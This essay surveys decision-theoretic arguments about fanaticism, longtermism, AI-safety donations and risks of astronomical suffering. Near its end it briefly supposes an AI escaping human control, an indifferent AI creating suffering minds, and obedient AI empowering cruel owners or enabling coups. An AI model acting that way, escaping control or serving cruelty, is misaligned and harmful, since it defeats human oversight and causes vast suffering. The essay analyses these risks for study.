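Fanatics also have trouble with distant places and times. Wilkinson's argument, which uses ancient Egypt as an example, appeals to the idea that lives we can't affect shouldn't influence our choices. Beckstead and Thomas use the same idea with distant galaxies. Philosophers call this separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that if value has no upper limit, separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, whether or not one is a fanatic.

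The proof uses the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about gambling. A player flips a coin until it lands heads. The game creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The chances of these results are 1 in 2, 1 in 4, 1 in 8 and so on, so each result adds one life to the expected total. Because the number of possible results is unlimited, the expected total is infinite.

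We can call this game W. Two other games, X and Y, use the same coin plus a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. The table shows what happens when the bonus coin lands heads.

| First heads on flip | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
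| 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 31 | 32 | 32 |

Taken alone, X has a 1 in 2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1 in 4 chance of 3 and a 1 in 8 chance of 7. W has the same chances, but each outcome creates one more life, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason. So if separability holds, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But the last two columns are identical, so the two combinations always create the same number of lives.

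Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane first proved this result in 2009, and Zachary Goodsell applied it to population ethics. Fanatics can't fault moderates for violating separability, because nobody who thinks value is unlimited can satisfy both principles. They can adopt a weaker version that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and Russell agrees that such restricted principles still support fanaticism. Barrett replies that the restriction has no good motivation, because if distant lives are irrelevant to our choices, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes a gamble has. The restricted principle is also of little practical use, because we can't be certain that no distant alien ever played a St Petersburg game.

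Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent position in this area is very strange. Goodsell's later work defends a decision theory in which value has no upper limit, so one can accept the result without having to stop here.

The St Petersburg game causes fanatics another problem. Its expected value is infinite but every possible result is finite, so they have to regard the game as better than any result it could have. Barrett describes how someone could exploit this, using dollars instead of lives and assuming that every dollar counts equally. You own a St Petersburg ticket. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket in a separate game that pays $1 more at every stage, and you pay a small fee for the swap. The dealer then plays the new game in front of you, and it pays $9. Your old ticket is worth more to you than $9, so you will pay whatever the dealer asks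 to get it back. You would do the same whatever sum the new game paid, so you were bound to lose money once you made the first swap.

Barrett concludes that fanaticism has no advantage in consistency to make up for its extreme implications. That seems right about separability, where neither side can keep all the principles it wants. The continuum argument still has some force, because accepting a vague boundary is a real drawback, though a smaller one than accepting Dyson's Wager.

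### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to refuse such a gamble is to treat small enough probabilities as zero, which philosophers call discounting small probabilities. The idea is at least three centuries old, but its supporters have never agreed on a threshold. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, Condorcet 1 in 144,768 and Monton 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, so many projects that Buffon's would rule out could still count under Monton's.

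The simplest version ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can't work, because any outcome can be divided into more specific, less probable ones. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years can be divided into a very large number of tiny chances, each of living those ten years in a slightly different way. A person who ignored all of these tiny chances would see no value in the 50 percent chance.

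They describe a better version, tail discounting, which sets aside the best and worst extremes of each gamble and uses them only to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the St Petersburg game is worth about 14 lives instead of infinitely many. Surprisingly, though, tail discounting can still favor a tiny change in the probability of a vast outcome. Suppose there is already a 1 percent chance that 10<sup>27</sup> people will exist whatever you do. That outcome is then too likely to be set aside as an extreme, so a project that raises its probability by 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> beats saving 1,000 people for certain. For this reason, Barrett prefers to discount small probabilities of *making* an enormous difference, whatever would have happened anyway.

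Barrett's rule conflicts with stochastic dominance, and it also lets a dealer take your money. Suppose, for simplicity, that you ignore any probability of 5 percent or less, and that you are certain to receive $1 million. For a small fee, the dealer offers you a $50 bonus that comes with a 5 percent chance of losing the million. You ignore the danger and accept. He repeats the offer, and you accept again. Your chance of losing the million is now 10 percent, which is too large to ignore, so you pay him to restore your original position. Barrett thinks fanatics face worse traps, since the St Petersburg dealer can charge them any amount.

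A more practical problem arises when many people follow the rule. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each plan an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a deadly virus. If each treats its own risk as negligible and goes ahead, the chance of at least one release is about 63 percent. A regulator could consider all the experiments together, but would then need a principled way to decide which risks to group. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether one donation to AI safety is a long shot or a small share of a worthwhile programme, which affects how much of longtermism is compatible with the rule.

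### Putting a ceiling on value

Many economists and decision theorists prefer to cap the value of an outcome and leave probabilities unchanged. Suppose no improvement, however large, can be worth more than a trillion lives. A 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of anything is then worth at most a millionth of a life, so a donor should save one person for certain instead. This cap also gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. According to Barrett, the approach can also avoid the dealers' traps, an advantage over both fanaticism and discounting.

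The main drawback of a ceiling on value is that good things have to count for less and less as the total approaches it. That is natural for money, since a millionaire gets little from another dollar, but much less natural for lives. The ten-billionth person to escape a painful disease benefits as much as the first. A ceiling on badness seems even harder to defend, because it means one more person in agony hardly matters if enough others are already suffering.

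Some supporters reply that every life has the same value and only its weight in decisions, which economists call utility, declines. This makes the theory easier to state, but the practical results are the same. Suppose one charity will certainly save 1,000 people and another has a 90 percent chance of creating 10<sup>27</sup> good lives. Most people who value additional lives would choose the 90 percent chance. But if the world is already so close to the ceiling that saving 1,000 people would cover 95 percent of the remaining distance, the theory favors saving them.

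In another of Barrett's cases, you are almost certain that ten billion people exist, but there is a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance that you are alone. You can either add 10<sup>60</sup> happy people if the ten billion exist or add one companion if you are alone. If ten billion lives already bring total value close enough to the ceiling, you should choose the companion. Barrett calls this result worse than fanatical, since it favours a tiny chance of a tiny gain over a near-certain chance of an enormous one.

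A ceiling on value also makes distant events relevant again. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, total value might already be near the ceiling, and greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value. A supporter could set the ceiling high enough to make this unlikely, but the higher the ceiling, the more long shots the theory would again accept.

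These problems make a middle position attractive. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. Two reasonable donors could then disagree about a long shot without either making a mistake. This view fits the state of the arguments well, but it offers little help to a foundation whose staff must agree on one budget.

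### Double or nothing

The trouble starts with gambles at nearly even odds. Of everyone discussed here, Sam Bankman-Fried went furthest in accepting them, and with the least hesitation. He had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in 2022. Cowen asked about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided that the second Earth really did double the total value. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until almost certainly nothing was left. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with an enormously valuable world.

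This is the same bet as the button in Sam Atis's thought experiment. The odds in a single round are close to those of a coin toss. Bankman-Fried's answer requires only that two Earths are worth twice as much as one, and that a gamble is worth exactly its expected value, which economists call risk neutrality. If each further doubling also counts in full, with no upper limit on value, there is never a reason to stop. After 62 rounds, the chance that anything survives is below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, about as small as after the 4,124 trades in the continuum argument. Each of those trades multiplied the expected value by 9.9, whereas all 62 rounds of Cowen's game together multiply it by only about 3.4.

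Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve this problem. Someone who considers one round at a time never meets a probability small enough to ignore, so they never stop. Someone who plans the whole sequence in advance and uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would refuse to commit to 14 rounds, but would still commit to 13, which leaves about a 1 in 6,300 chance that anything survives.

Even slight risk aversion is enough reason to refuse the first round. With a 51 percent chance of winning, the round is worth playing only if the second Earth adds at least 96 percent as much value as the first, because 0.51 × 1.96 is about 1. People can also refuse on moral grounds, since the game has a 49 percent chance of killing everyone alive, none of whom agreed to play, and the people on the new Earth would not miss anything if nobody created them.

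## Does rejecting gambles on tiny probabilities mean giving up longtermism too?

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities. One distributes malaria nets, and the donation has a 90 percent chance of saving ten children who would each live another 70 years, so its expected value is 630 years of life. The other works to prevent extinction. The same donation to this charity lowers the risk by only 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, but at least 9 billion billion years of human life are at stake, so its expected value is at least 9,000 years.

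The stranger in Bostrom's mugging also has a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of being able to deliver his happy days. Someone who keeps their wallet because that probability is too small to act on should, it seems, also choose the malaria nets. If longtermism comes out ahead only when tiny probabilities are multiplied by vast stakes, any rule against paying the mugger also rules out longtermism. Tarsney's model of lasting effects adds to the worry, since longtermism's advantage in it can depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

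### When one value outweighs all the others

If McLaughlin is right, a rule about probabilities would solve only part of the problem. In the 1996 article on which he relies, Cowen argues that wellbeing either outweighs everything else or counts for less and less. He also comes close to giving a recipe for absurd conclusions, which is to start with an obvious choice and keep adding tiny amounts of pleasure, pain or probability to the worse option, spread over many people, times or possible worlds. Keeping your wallet is the obvious choice when a stranger promises nothing for it, and the mugging works by adding to the promise. The repugnant conclusion has the same structure but involves no small probabilities.

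When Cowen raised some of these points in an interview, MacAskill proposed dividing one's confidence among several moral theories so that no single theory determines every choice. McLaughlin replies that the usual methods of combining theories put them all on one scale, so the theory that assigns the largest stakes still dominates.

Cowen suggested treating utilitarianism as "a mid-scale theory", useful for judging rent control or tariffs but not for deciding how to live or what to do about infinite universes.

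McLaughlin's own answer, that some values can't be compared, is a limited defense against longtermism. It doesn't settle whether AI safety or malaria nets do more good, because a donor choosing between them is comparing lives with lives, and those are easy to compare if future lives count equally. It is more useful against the idea that a large enough future could override promises, rights or loyalty to one's family.

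### Whose probability counts?

According to Thornley's summary, Greaves and MacAskill respond to the charge of fanaticism by saying that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences of its own, and that the probabilities in their argument might not be small enough for the problem to arise.

Whether the probabilities are small depends on which event we mean. One column of the table starts from a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure. The other starts from 5 percent, the median answer in Grace's survey of AI researchers. In both columns, each $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk.

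| Event | If the risk is 0.1 percent | If the risk is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| A whole field spending $10 billion averts it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| One funder's $1 billion averts it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One donor's $4,000 averts it | 1 in 25 billion | 1 in 500 million |

None of these probabilities is close to the 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> in Pettigrew's example. At $4,000 per child, his donor would need about $36,000 to save nine children in expectation. On the cautious estimate, giving that sum would have about a 1 in 3 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is hundreds of thousands of times higher than in the example.

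Some longtermist projects have lower odds of making a difference. Newberry estimates that spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would lower the risk of extinction this century by 1 in 300 billion. Someone who refuses to act on odds that low would have to give up the whole asteroid programme but could keep the AI one.

An average American voter has roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would save 120,000 more lives, the vote saves a five-hundredth of a life in expectation, which seems a good reason to spend an hour at the polls. A $4,000 donation to AI safety is about eight times less likely to be decisive than that vote if the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, and about 400 times less likely if the risk is 0.1 percent. To match the vote's chance of being decisive, a donor would have to give about $33,000 at the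 higher risk and $1.7 million at the lower.

Greaves and MacAskill also use the example of seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt. But wearing one takes almost no effort and voting takes an hour, whereas $4,000 given to AI safety could have saved a child's life if donated elsewhere. These examples show that acting on small probabilities can be sensible, but they don't show that it is worth a large sacrifice.

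### If small probabilities count as zero

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism holds even if we should ignore small probabilities. Kosonen considers three ways that ignoring them might undermine longtermism: the risk of catastrophe might be too small to count, the future might be too short once we ignore its least likely versions, or our chance of making a difference might be negligible.

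The risk of an AI catastrophe is well above most proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. Even if the risk were tiny, tail discounting would still count it, because that rule excludes only the very best and worst outcomes. Extinction probably isn't one of those, since there are serious chances of both better and worse futures.

Suppose we then ignore space settlement and digital minds. A $10,000 donation to malaria nets saves about 2.5 people. The same donation to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, so it does better if more than 25 billion future lives are at stake. If 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, that many people will live over 182 years. Kosonen counts only lives after the first century, and humanity might not survive that long. Allowing for this, she calculates that humanity's expected lifespan has to be only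 265 years, which is possible even with a constant extinction risk of up to about 31 percent per century.

The result depends on birth rates. If Geruso and Spears are right that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born on current trends, the two donations do about equally well. The other longtermist causes need a much longer future. On the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use, preparing for pandemics needs a future of about a million years, and looking for asteroids needs one of more than 600 million.

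The hardest problem is that a donation may have too small a chance of making a difference. Buffon set his threshold at 1 in 10,000 because that is about a 56-year-old's chance of dying on any given day, and most people ignore that risk. On the cautious estimate of what AI safety achieves, the smallest donation that meets the threshold is $10 billion for Buffon, about $690 million for Condorcet and five cents for Monton.

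Kosonen replies that we should sometimes consider what a group can achieve. Imagine that an asteroid is approaching and a million people each have a cheap interceptor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it. If they all fire, the Earth is almost certain to survive, but if each person treats their own chance as zero, nobody fires and everyone dies. Each donation to AI safety also has only a tiny chance of preventing extinction, but Kosonen thinks the donors' combined chance is not negligible.

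A commenter on a summary of Kosonen's paper objected that a utilitarian should compare only the available options. Each person can decide whether to fire their own interceptor but not what the other 999,999 people do, so it is unclear why the group's probability should matter to that person's choice. Kosonen discusses some possible justifications. Rule utilitarians, for example, follow the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them, and they would reject "never fire" because its general acceptance would have terrible results.

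The objection has force against individual donors, but not against a foundation or government that controls $1 billion. Oddly, with a threshold of 1 in a million, a foundation could justify funding AI safety but 250,000 people with $4,000 each could not, even though their money would buy the same research.

A threshold like this is also not really an objection to longtermism. If it requires a longtermist to ignore the 1 in 25 billion chance that their $4,000 will prevent the catastrophe, it requires the same of someone who cares only about the 8 billion people alive now, since their $4,000 has the same chance of preventing it.

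### A ceiling on value

Capping the value of outcomes distinguishes AI safety from the mugger more clearly. At $4,000 per life, giving $100 to a health charity saves 0.025 lives. On the cautious estimate, giving $100 to AI safety has a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, so it does as much good as the health donation if preventing extinction is worth 25 billion lives. Paying the mugger $100 does as much good only if his prize is worth 25 trillion lives.

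If the most any improvement can be worth is between 25 billion and 25 trillion lives, a donor should prefer AI safety to the health charity but still refuse the mugger. If the maximum is a trillion lives, AI safety is 40 times as good as the charity.

This also weakens Cowen's dilemma. Additional wellbeing eventually stops counting, but it can keep its full value until the population is far larger than any that has ever lived. Scale then matters in every decision about malaria, poverty or war, and stops mattering only when the stakes are as large as a quadrillion lives.

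The range spans only a factor of 1,000, and it depends on the estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the true effect is 1,000 times smaller, the range vanishes. A ceiling also cuts the advantage from 40 trillion times to 40 times, so errors in the estimate no longer seem harmless and a donor has to care whether the research is any good.

The result changes if the ceiling applies to the total value of history instead of to each improvement. Suppose humanity's survival would bring that total close to the ceiling. Saving 250,000 people now would then add almost nothing in the futures where we survive, while extinction would lose most of the possible value. A ceiling meant to avoid fanaticism can therefore make a small reduction in extinction risk more important relative to helping people today.

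### Risk aversion can point either way

Many people would reject a long shot because they dislike risk. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Standard expected utility theory can't explain this choice if each new species adds the same value.

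The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that can. A person starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person might square that chance. Sheila's 50 percent chance of 100 birds then gets a weight of 25 percent, so it is worth 25 birds, less than the certain 49.

Pettigrew applies this theory to two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, but some of its efforts to prolong the future also make a long and miserable one slightly more likely. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. The table gives the changes in probability that Pettigrew assumes, where ε is a very small number, and illustrative values.

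| Future | Value | Effect of the Happy Future Fund | Effect of the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | +3ε | −2ε |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10 | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 0 | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −100 | +ε | −2ε |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by 220ε, and one to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by 20ε. Suppose a donor squares probabilities as Sheila does and, before donating, gives the four futures chances of 10, 70, 19 and 1 percent. Avoiding a miserable future gets the most weight, because the donor is nearly certain of it. Under this weighting, a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the value by 64ε, while one to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by 296ε.

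Risk aversion has turned an argument for preventing extinction into an argument for hastening it. The size of ε makes no difference, since it multiplies every figure equally. Under Buchak's theory, then, tiny probabilities of vast outcomes can still decide what we should do, and the far future can still outweigh everything else, though it may be a reason against ensuring our survival.

This conclusion depends on how good we expect the future to be. If the chance of a long and happy future rises above 50 percent and the chance of a mediocre one falls by the same amount, the same risk-averse donor prefers the Happy Future Fund. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that trying to improve the future makes a miserable one more likely. A project that prevents extinction and makes a miserable future less likely is attractive no matter how risk-averse the donor is.

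Pettigrew also claims that morality requires caution. He argues that a moral decision should reflect the attitudes to risk of everyone it affects, with extra weight on the cautious. But a choice about extinction helps to determine who will exist, so there is no fixed group whose attitudes to combine. In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents the argument "as a challenge to longtermism", not as a case for ending humanity.

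Buchak reaches a different conclusion from the same theory. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that a fixed sum is better spent on averting extinction than on improving the health of people alive now, but better spent on their health than on making a wonderful future more likely. The conclusions can differ because a cautious person would try to prevent extinction if it is the worst possible outcome, but might prefer extinction if the worst outcome is a long and miserable future.

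One response is that a person makes many moral decisions, so risks that look alarming individually tend to even out. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of choices, and that this should guide each choice. This is a good reason not to be very cautious about a series of health grants. It is less convincing for extinction, because a thousand donations towards preventing the same catastrophe all depend on one outcome, so their risks don't even out.

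### How uncertainty about everything else changes the choice

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to justify ordinary expected-value reasoning without its fanatical extremes. He proposes that we may choose any option unless another stochastically dominates it, which is the test in Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt. By itself, this rule is far too permissive, because it would let someone choose a 51 percent chance of saving ten people over a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000.

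But we are also uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains, and that makes the rule much stricter. Suppose an option has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. But it can still raise the chance that the whole world contains at least 700 units of value, where one unit is the value of one life. Success lifts the world to that level if it would otherwise contain 698 or 699 units, while failure drops it below that level if it would otherwise contain 700. When those three totals are about equally likely, the gamble raises the chance of reaching 700. If the same is true at every other level, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and Tarsney's rule requires us to take it.

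Dominance only requires the probabilities to change slowly from one level to the next, so wide uncertainty makes it easier to achieve. Tarsney illustrates this with an agent who is 95 percent sure that the value of everything else lies within a range of 1,000 lives. Each gamble in the table has a 50 percent chance of causing one death.

| Possible benefit | Chance needed for positive expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
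|---|---|---|
| Saving 2 lives | 25 percent | 25.2 percent |
| Saving 2,000 lives | 0.025 percent | 0.3 percent |

The rule almost exactly matches expected value for the modest gamble. For the long shot, it requires a chance about 12 times higher than expected value does, so taking the gamble is optional over a range of probabilities.

Tarsney then compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of securing an astronomically large future. The gamble dominates only if its probability is greater than roughly 1 divided by the width of our uncertainty. That width is the shortest range, measured in lives, with a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. Tarsney considers a billion lives a safe minimum for it. Expected-value reasoning then becomes optional only when the gamble's probability is below about 1 in a billion, however large the future at stake. At a probability of 1 in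 10<sup>30</sup>, Tarsney finds it plausible that we may save the one life instead.

The one-in-a-billion threshold applies when the alternative is saving one life for certain, and it rises with the number of lives we could otherwise save. A donor with $4,000 could save one life. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 5 percent, giving the money to AI safety instead has a 1 in 500 million chance of preventing it, so the donor is required to do so. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the chance is 1 in 25 billion and the donation is optional. The same conclusions hold for a foundation with $1 billion, because it has 250,000 times the chance of preventing catastrophe but could otherwise save 250,000 times as many people.

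These answers change if our uncertainty is wider, as Tarsney expects. We don't know how many galaxies there are, how many of them contain life or whether those lives are good. Once the width of our uncertainty exceeds 25 billion lives, the rule requires the $4,000 donation even on the cautious estimate. Once it exceeds about 25 trillion, the rule also requires us to pay the mugger $100 for a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of a large enough prize. The width works like the ceiling on value, and nothing guarantees that it falls between these two figures, where the rule requires the donation but not the payment to the mugger.

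Tarsney is willing to accept some gambles that seem fanatical. If they turn out to be stochastically dominant, we will have found a better argument for them, which would be "an unexpected and practically important discovery". This is reasonable if we trust stochastic dominance more than our intuitions about long shots, as most decision theorists probably do. But the reasoning applies mainly to people who care about the total amount of value in the world. Someone who only wants to help particular people, and gives no weight to the value in distant galaxies, has much less of the uncertainty that the result depends on.

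### What each rule leaves standing

The table applies the rules to AI safety, using the estimate that $1 billion removes at least 1 percent of the risk.

| Rule | Concern for people alive now | Modest longtermism | Strong longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore small chances that your own act makes a difference | Justifies large programmes, but not small donations unless the threshold is very low | Stands for governments and large funders | Fails for most individual donors |
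| Ignore small chances only when the whole group's chance is small | Stands | Stands | Stands if more than about 25 billion future lives are at stake |
| Ignore the best and worst extremes | Stands | Stands | Stands unless a long, good future is itself an extreme |
| Cap the value of any improvement | Stands | Stands | Stands if the cap is above 25 billion lives, but loses its astronomical margin |
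| Give extra weight to worse outcomes | Stands | Stands, with more effort to avoid the worst futures | The far future can still dominate, but may count against survival |
| Reject only stochastically dominated options | Stands | Stands | Required above a threshold set by our uncertainty, optional below it |
| Deny that all values can be compared | Stands | Stands | Can still rank charities, but cannot override every other value |

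## Why do some move from preventing extinction to preventing astronomical suffering?

Greaves and MacAskill's 10<sup>24</sup> future lives are a reason to prevent extinction only if enough of those lives are good. Someone can accept the number and accept acting on small probabilities, but still ask what these people or digital minds would experience. If many of them would suffer terribly, a larger future could be worse.

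David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out this worry in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The centre is a British charity that studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale. Althaus and Gloor define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of events that would cause "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering. They imagine a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals in which some event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. This would hardly be an existential catastrophe, since there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. But the unhappy beings would outnumber everyone now alive by about a quadrillion to one.

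Conversely, a dystopia need not involve astronomical suffering, as Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, points out.

Some people put s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) first because they give suffering more moral weight than happiness. Others weigh the two equally but think that very bad futures are fairly likely, or that extra effort to prevent them would achieve more because so few people work on it.

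### Can happiness make up for suffering?

Tobias Baumann (2017), who wrote a widely used introduction to s-risks, argues for working on them because he thinks reducing severe suffering is the most urgent moral task. He also points out that someone can worry about s-risks while believing that a utopian future is quite possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page gives the charity's milder view that large amounts of happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering.

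DiGiovanni, who also developed the unawareness objection to longtermism, defends such views by appealing to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the very repugnant conclusion, a harsher version of the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world contains ten billion people at happiness 100 who never suffer. A second contains 100 billion people in torment, at −100, and a much larger group at 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living. On the total view, the second world is better once the larger group exceeds 1.1 quadrillion people. Giving suffering ten times as much weight only raises the threshold to 10.1 quadrillion.

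One can avoid the conclusion altogether by holding that no amount of happiness makes up for sufficiently intense suffering. Philosophers call this a lexical view because it ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. On such a view, almost any large future is bad in itself, since some people in it will surely suffer that intensely.

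Lexical views can be fanatical too. They can imply that a mediocre world is better than a near-perfect one that carries a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of a single hour of agony. DiGiovanni replies that tiny probabilities also dominate ordinary expected-value reasoning, and that the usual argument against lexical views has the same structure as the devil's trades in Beckstead and Thomas's paper. Each step of that argument reduces the pain slightly and increases the number of sufferers, until agony becomes a pinprick. Defenders of lexical views can also give Barrett's answer that the boundary is vague. That answer defends the existence of a boundary but doesn't solve the problem of the single hour.

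Our intuitions are a poor guide to how much more suffering should count than happiness. Most people think a world of only intense pain would be far worse than a world of only intense, mindless pleasure would be good. This may reflect a real moral difference, or it may reflect that humans have experienced deeper misery than joy, which future technology could change. Our intuitions could also be biased towards giving suffering too little weight, because a species that judged life not worth its pains would probably leave few descendants.

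Many people think we must not create miserable lives but have no reason to create happy ones. If that is literally true, new lives in the distant future can only count against humanity's survival, even if most of them are good.

### When does survival become bad in expectation?

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures. The tickets are worth having if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than one's exchange rate, which is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering.

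Suppose that humanity's survival would lead to one of three futures, with these illustrative values:

| Future | Probability | Units of happiness | Units of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and good | 60 percent | 1,000 | 10 |
| Large and terrible | 2 percent | 0 | 1,000 |
| Small | 38 percent | About 0 | About 0 |

Expected happiness is 600 units. Expected suffering is 26 units, of which 6 come from the good future and 20 from the terrible one. If each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, survival is worth

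600 − 26*w*,

which is positive only if *w* is below about 23. The next table changes the probability of the terrible future, taking the difference from the small one.

| Chance of the terrible future | Weight at which survival becomes bad | Share of expected suffering in the terrible future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 86 | 14 percent |
| 2 percent | 23 | 77 percent |
| 10 percent | 5.7 | 94 percent |
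| 30 percent | 2.0 | 98 percent |

The last column affects which projects to choose. *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) examines the hypothesis that a small fraction of possible futures accounts for most of the suffering we should expect. In the top row, the hypothesis is false, so someone who wants to reduce suffering should mainly try to remove the remaining misery from good futures. In the other rows, preventing terrible futures matters more.

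Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. In the example, that ratio would require the terrible future to have a chance of at most 6 in 10 million and the good future to contain almost no suffering. Althaus and Gloor call such confidence unwarranted. They expect more happiness than suffering, perhaps considerably more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so the typical future may be worse than the average suggests.

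A person can prioritize preventing terrible futures while still thinking that humanity's survival is good overall. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent, the chances in the first table apply if humanity survives, and a donor can remove 1 percent of either the extinction risk or the risk of a terrible future. Reducing the extinction risk is worth 0.002 × (600 − 26*w*). Reducing the risk of a terrible future, so that a small future replaces it, is worth 0.8 × 0.0002 × 1,000*w*. These values are equal when *w* is about 5.7. A donor whose weight is between 5.7 and 23 should therefore welcome humanity's survival but spend the money on preventing terrible futures.

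If suffering and happiness count equally, preventing extinction does about seven times as much good in this example. Work on s-risks could still come first if the same money removed a share of the risk more than seven times as large. That is possible in a very small field. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. In *New book on s-risks* (2022), Baumann announced a book he had written partly because no comprehensive introduction to the subject existed. But a field may also be small because nobody has found a project that clearly works, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of money reduces these risks.

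### Suffering as a by-product

Baumann's main precedent is factory farming. Most people who buy cheap meat don't want animals to suffer, but technology, economic incentives and indifference were enough to produce suffering on an enormous scale. Companies might create conscious digital workers for similar reasons. Such minds could be cheap to copy and hard to empathise with, and we have no reliable way to tell whether they are conscious.

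Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, updated until 2019) describes several ways this could happen. A civilisation might simulate the evolution of life on countless planets, including the animals that die painfully soon after birth. Its software might contain "suffering subroutines", useful processes that resemble pain in our brains closely enough to be painful themselves. An AI indifferent to people would not necessarily leave the universe empty, because it might need minds to run its factories and experiments.

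Bostrom estimates that computers around one star could run 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If only one in a trillion of them suffered, ten trillion minds would be suffering, more than a thousand times the present human population.

Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that the same processes might create happy minds by accident. They argue, however, that the things people value require many conditions, while suffering requires far fewer, so a process aimed at neither is more likely to produce suffering. Evolution supports this to some extent, since it has filled nature with animals that die young. But evolution is a single example, and designers could give software warning signals without pain.

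### Cruelty and conflict

An s-risk can also arise because someone wants others to suffer. *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises a proposal by Althaus and Baumann to keep people with traits such as sadism and psychopathy out of power. Such people seem more likely than average to gain powerful positions, and far more likely to do great harm there. They could also start wars or undermine institutions, so the summary treats malevolence as worsening many risks rather than as a separate risk.

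*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is about dogmatic political and religious movements, not fanaticism about tiny probabilities. It suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics using an AI that does what they intend, rather than from an AI that escapes human control. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* explains that many fanatical ideologies call for extreme punishment of outsiders. Advanced technology could make such punishment vast and lasting. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its authors contrasts fanatics with mere conquerors, who would have no reason to torture anyone forever and might accept a compromise.

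This changes what AI safety has to achieve. A technique that makes AI obey its owner reduces the risk that the AI takes over, but it could make a cruel owner more dangerous. The essay on ideological fanaticism therefore recommends controls on computing power, better information security and measures against AI-enabled coups.

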